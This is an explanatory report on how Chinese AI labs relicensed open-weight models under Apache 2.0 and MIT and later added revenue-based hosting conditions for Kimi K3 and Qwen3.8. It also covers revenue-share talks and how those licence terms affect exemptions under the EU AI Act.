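
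## Why did labs move to Apache 2.0 and MIT, and which conditions came back?

Between May 2024 and August 2025, every lab whose language models had carried the 2023 conditions released at least one new model under Apache 2.0 or MIT. A company could use these models commercially without filling in a form, sending an email or counting its users. Most of these labs kept the old terms for their older models. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI added a revenue threshold to the licence for its largest model, and Alibaba did the same about two weeks later.

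### The permissive releases

01.AI changed its licence first. *Yi*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, lists the Yi-1.5 models under Apache 2.0 with a date of May 2024. 01.AI also relicensed its earlier Yi models, which the other labs mostly did not do with theirs. The month of that relicensing is less certain, because the index's date is for Yi-1.5.

Relicensing the original models did not change the licences on the many derivatives that other developers had published. The *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* had required those developers to give their users a copy of the old terms, so the old licence was still on their pages. In *license update*, Chen-01AI, a 01.AI employee who worked with outside developers, proposed the licence change for one derivative and asked its makers to switch their other Yi derivatives. They accepted the proposed edit. If a developer never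 responded, the derivative kept its outdated label, and a cautious company might still have registered with 01.AI unnecessarily.

Alibaba Cloud moved to Apache 2.0 in stages. It released most of Qwen2 under that licence in June 2024 but kept the user cap on the 72B model. Qwen2.5, released in September, had two exceptions, the 72B model, which kept the cap, and the 3B model, which was limited to research use. Qwen3 had no exceptions, even for its largest model, which has 235 billion parameters.

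| Date | Release | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Yi-1.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Apache 2.0, except the 72B |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Apache 2.0, except the 3B and 72B |
| 15 January 2025 | InternLM3-8B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | MIT |
| March 2025 | Skywork-R1V | MIT |
| April 2025 | GLM-4-0414 | MIT |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 |
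| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | MIT |
| August 2025 | Baichuan-M2 | Apache 2.0 |

The old models mostly kept their terms, so a company had to check the licence for the exact version it used. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B requires commercial users to register, but GLM-4-9B-0414, which came out ten months later, is under MIT. Baichuan 2 and Qwen2.5-72B also kept their conditions. A company could usually avoid the old conditions by moving to a newer and better model, which may be why the labs didn't relicense the old ones.

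### Why the conditions went

According to Chen's message, 01.AI switched because Apache 2.0 allows freer use and distribution and so promotes "open collaboration and innovation". Apache 2.0 had the same advantages in November 2023, when 01.AI chose a registration form instead, so they don't explain the timing. The other labs' reasons are mostly inferred.

The move to Apache 2.0 and MIT began before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which is the popular explanation for it. Yi-1.5 and Qwen2 came out more than six months before R1, and InternLM3 came out five days before it. R1 could well have influenced Zhipu, Kunlun Tech and Baichuan, which all switched later. DeepSeek released it under MIT in January 2025 and expressly allowed others to train their own models on its output. R1 was close to the best American models of the time and became famous worldwide within days. After that, a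 Chinese lab with a weaker model and a registration form had little to offer a developer. DeepSeek itself adopted MIT fairly late, having released earlier models under a custom licence with a list of banned uses.

Competition for developers fits the whole period better. Developers choosing between two similar models tend to pick the one that needs no legal review, and they already had a good option in September 2023, when the French startup Mistral released its 7B model under Apache 2.0. Popular models also attract more users, because people write tools and fine-tuned versions for the models that others already use. Alibaba now counts over 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). The exceptions Alibaba made in 2024 are consistent with this motive, since it kept the cap on its largest model but put no conditions on most of the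 sizes that a developer could fine-tune on modest hardware.

Moonshot's history is further evidence that labs needed openness to get noticed. Its first Kimi model was closed. According to the newsletter Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company decided to open the weights of later generations. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there started using those models.

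Registration probably also brought in too few customers to be worth keeping, since companies could skip the form unnoticed. If the forms had been a good source of customers, Zhipu would have had good reason to require one for its flagship, GLM-4.5, but it didn't. This is only indirect evidence, since the labs didn't publish any figures on registrations and sales.

Baichuan and Kunlun Tech may have had a simpler reason. Baichuan built M2, a medical model, on Qwen2.5-32B, and Kunlun Tech used a DeepSeek version of the same Qwen model for the language part of Skywork-R1V. Neither lab had paid for the most expensive stage of training, so each had less to protect than in 2023. Apache 2.0 would still have let them add conditions to their own changes.

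### Kimi K3

The first new threshold came in July 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a lightly edited MIT licence, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB as *Modified MIT License*. The edit only requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Companies of any size can use the model without asking Moonshot for permission.

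Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 27 July 2026. The licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps the naming rule and adds a condition for companies that sell Model as a Service. It defines this as giving third parties access to run or fine-tune a language model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

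*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) sets the K2 and K3 clauses side by side. Both use a $20 million threshold, but K2's applies to one product's monthly revenue and K3's new clause applies to a whole group's annual revenue. In yearly terms, the threshold fell from $240 million to $20 million, while the consequence of crossing it grew from having to display a name to having to negotiate a contract.

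The K3 clause also covers uses other than hosting K3. Its definition includes access to any language model, and it requires the agreement for "any commercial purpose". Amazon sells access to many models through its cloud division, so its retail arm would need Moonshot's agreement to put K3 in a shopping assistant. A retailer of the same size with no hosting business would not need it.

Two kinds of use are exempt. First, a company of any size can use K3 internally, as long as no third party gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities. A bank, for example, could run K3 for its own staff without contacting Moonshot. Second, anyone can use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a hosting partner that Moonshot has certified. Moonshot collects from the partner rather than from the partner's customers.

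Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page labels the licence "kimi-k3.1-pro", so the company did not go back to plain MIT. Moonshot seems unlikely to have dropped the hosting clause while it was still negotiating with hosts, but the label doesn't show whether the terms are identical to K3's.

### Qwen3.8 and Qwen4

Alibaba soon followed Moonshot. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* reported Alibaba's plan before the release and described it as mirroring Moonshot's. Qwen dates the release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights to 12 August 2026, 16 days after K3's. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B followed on 14 August under Apache 2.0.

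The Max licence has the same naming rule as Kimi's, with the same two figures. According to eWeek, a business that offers Model as a Service or an "AI work assistant" also needs a separate licence if its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead describes the $50 million as the revenue of services built on the model. A host with $60 million in total revenue and $1 million from Qwen would therefore need a licence only on eWeek's account. That account is safer to plan around because the K3 licence also uses the phrase "aggregate revenue", and there it clearly means the revenue of the whole group.

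Alibaba also held back features from the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, which handles only text and lacks the hosted version's million-token context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). The downloadable 27B model has its full capabilities.

Alibaba also set conditions on a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Qwen released under the Qwen Community License 1.0. A disappointed user asked why it wasn't Apache 2.0. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the model's main size as 125 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the Max model's. Its licence is stricter than the Max model's, because any company with a Model as a Service or AI work assistant business needs a separate licence for commercial use, whatever its revenue.

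The community licence defines an AI work assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work, and gives two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. The definition excludes translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside other kinds of software. The purpose is therefore easier to see than with the 2023 cap on Qwen, which a small reseller could stay under indefinitely. Alibaba now restricts the businesses that compete with its cloud and its two assistants. The definition of Model as a Service matches K3's almost word for word, so for 2026 there is textual evidence that one Chinese lab borrowed from another.

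eWeek reads the split between the 27B and Max licences as a sales funnel. Developers start with the free model, grow, need the larger one, and "inevitably face the $50 million trigger". That overstates it. A games company or an airline could pass $50 million and never need a separate licence, because it sells neither model access nor a work assistant.

Alibaba kept the best model of its next generation closed, launching Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 only through its own API and apps, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. This was closer to a return to Alibaba's usual practice than Stan's contrast with earlier Qwen flagships suggests, because Qwen3.8 was the first generation in which Alibaba opened a Max-class model. Alibaba plans to release small and medium Qwen4 models openly in stages, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* ("Alibaba officially releases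 Qwen4").

Access to computing power may explain why Alibaba closed its flagship and Moonshot didn't. Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business and can serve Qwen4-Max itself. Moonshot is short of computing power and had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out. Interconnected argues that Moonshot almost certainly needs other companies' servers to meet demand, and a licence lets it earn something from those companies.

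### One hosting firm

A hypothetical firm sells API access to open-weight models. It has no affiliates and earns $25 million a year, $1 million of it from the model in question.

| Model | Separate agreement needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | No | The licence has only a naming rule |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Total revenue is above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | Total revenue is below $50 million |
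| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Yes | The rule has no revenue threshold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | Apache 2.0 |

The firm needs Moonshot's agreement for K3 even though K3 brings in only 4% of its revenue. It would still need that agreement if its K3 business shrank to $100,000. To avoid this, it could drop K3 or pass its customers' requests to a certified partner, which the licence exempts. Under Alibaba's terms, the firm can host the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship without asking but needs a licence for a model a small fraction of that size.

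Suppose Moonshot asks for 30% of the firm's $1 million in revenue from K3, or $300,000. If servers and electricity for K3 cost the firm $800,000, the payment would turn a $200,000 profit into a $100,000 loss. The firm would have to raise its price, get a better deal or stop offering the model.

### Revenue shares and the case for them

Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in return for letting them host the model. The talks were at an early stage, and the sides still had to settle the revenue split, access to data and how to audit token counts (tokens are the units of text that hosts bill for). Moonshot already had a revenue-sharing agreement with the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International, on undisclosed terms. Alibaba had not yet set its own percentage when The Next Web reported its plan.

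The argument for charging hosts is that free resale leaves the lab to pay for training alone. The Next Web adds that a price war in China, in which DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, has made it hard to earn much from selling access directly. A share of the hosts' income would give labs a reason to keep publishing large models. Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max gives this argument some support, since the realistic alternative to a conditional licence may be not releasing the weights at all. It is not yet known whether the revenue shares will bring in enough to pay for training.

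Critics object that the $20 million threshold is far too low to apply only to the largest companies. Interconnected calls it "comically low" and points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. On the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's K3, one user argued that the model is "not even open weights" because companies above the threshold need permission to serve it. Another replied that it was natural for Moonshot to protect costly work from "mega corps". The first user answered that a company below the threshold could hardly afford the hardware, which they put at about $1 million.

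Anyone can download K3, so it is an open-weight model in the ordinary sense. It isn't open source, because the Open Source Definition doesn't let a licence give one line of business worse terms than others, and Willison credits Moonshot with never calling it open source. The critics' practical objection, that most people will use K3 through a host and nearly every host needs a contract, is harder to answer. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and few users will run them on their own machines.

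The same user blamed the licence for the lack of price competition. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter at launch, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A revenue share would tend to keep prices up, but hosts may also have copied Moonshot's list price at first while they learned what the model cost to run.

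Contracts also expose Moonshot to American regulators. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might treat downloading open weights as a transfer of information, which the government would struggle to prohibit. But a signed agreement with a Chinese company is plainly a transaction, which the US Commerce Department can block on national security grounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and officials accuse it of using Anthropic's technology and illegally acquired Nvidia chips. Moonshot denies this.

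### The EU exemption

A lab that adds conditions to its licence can lose exemptions under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53 waives the documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, if the weights and certain information are public. Article 54 waives the requirement to appoint a representative on the same terms. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

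The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret this narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. That excludes the K3 and Qwen Community licences and would exclude most of the 2023 licences. Kimi K2's licence is less clearly excluded, because the guidelines let a licence require credit to the developer, and its only extra condition is a form of credit.

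The licence probably doesn't affect whether the largest models are exempt. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so it would exceed the threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so the Max model would probably not have been exempt even under Apache 2.0.

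The licence matters more for mid-sized models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion parameters at a time and would need about 278 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so under Apache 2.0 it would almost certainly have been exempt from the documentation duties in Europe. Alibaba took on those duties when it added the hosting condition. Qwen3.8-27B would reach the threshold at about 62 trillion tokens, so its Apache 2.0 licence keeps it exempt if Alibaba trained it on fewer than that.
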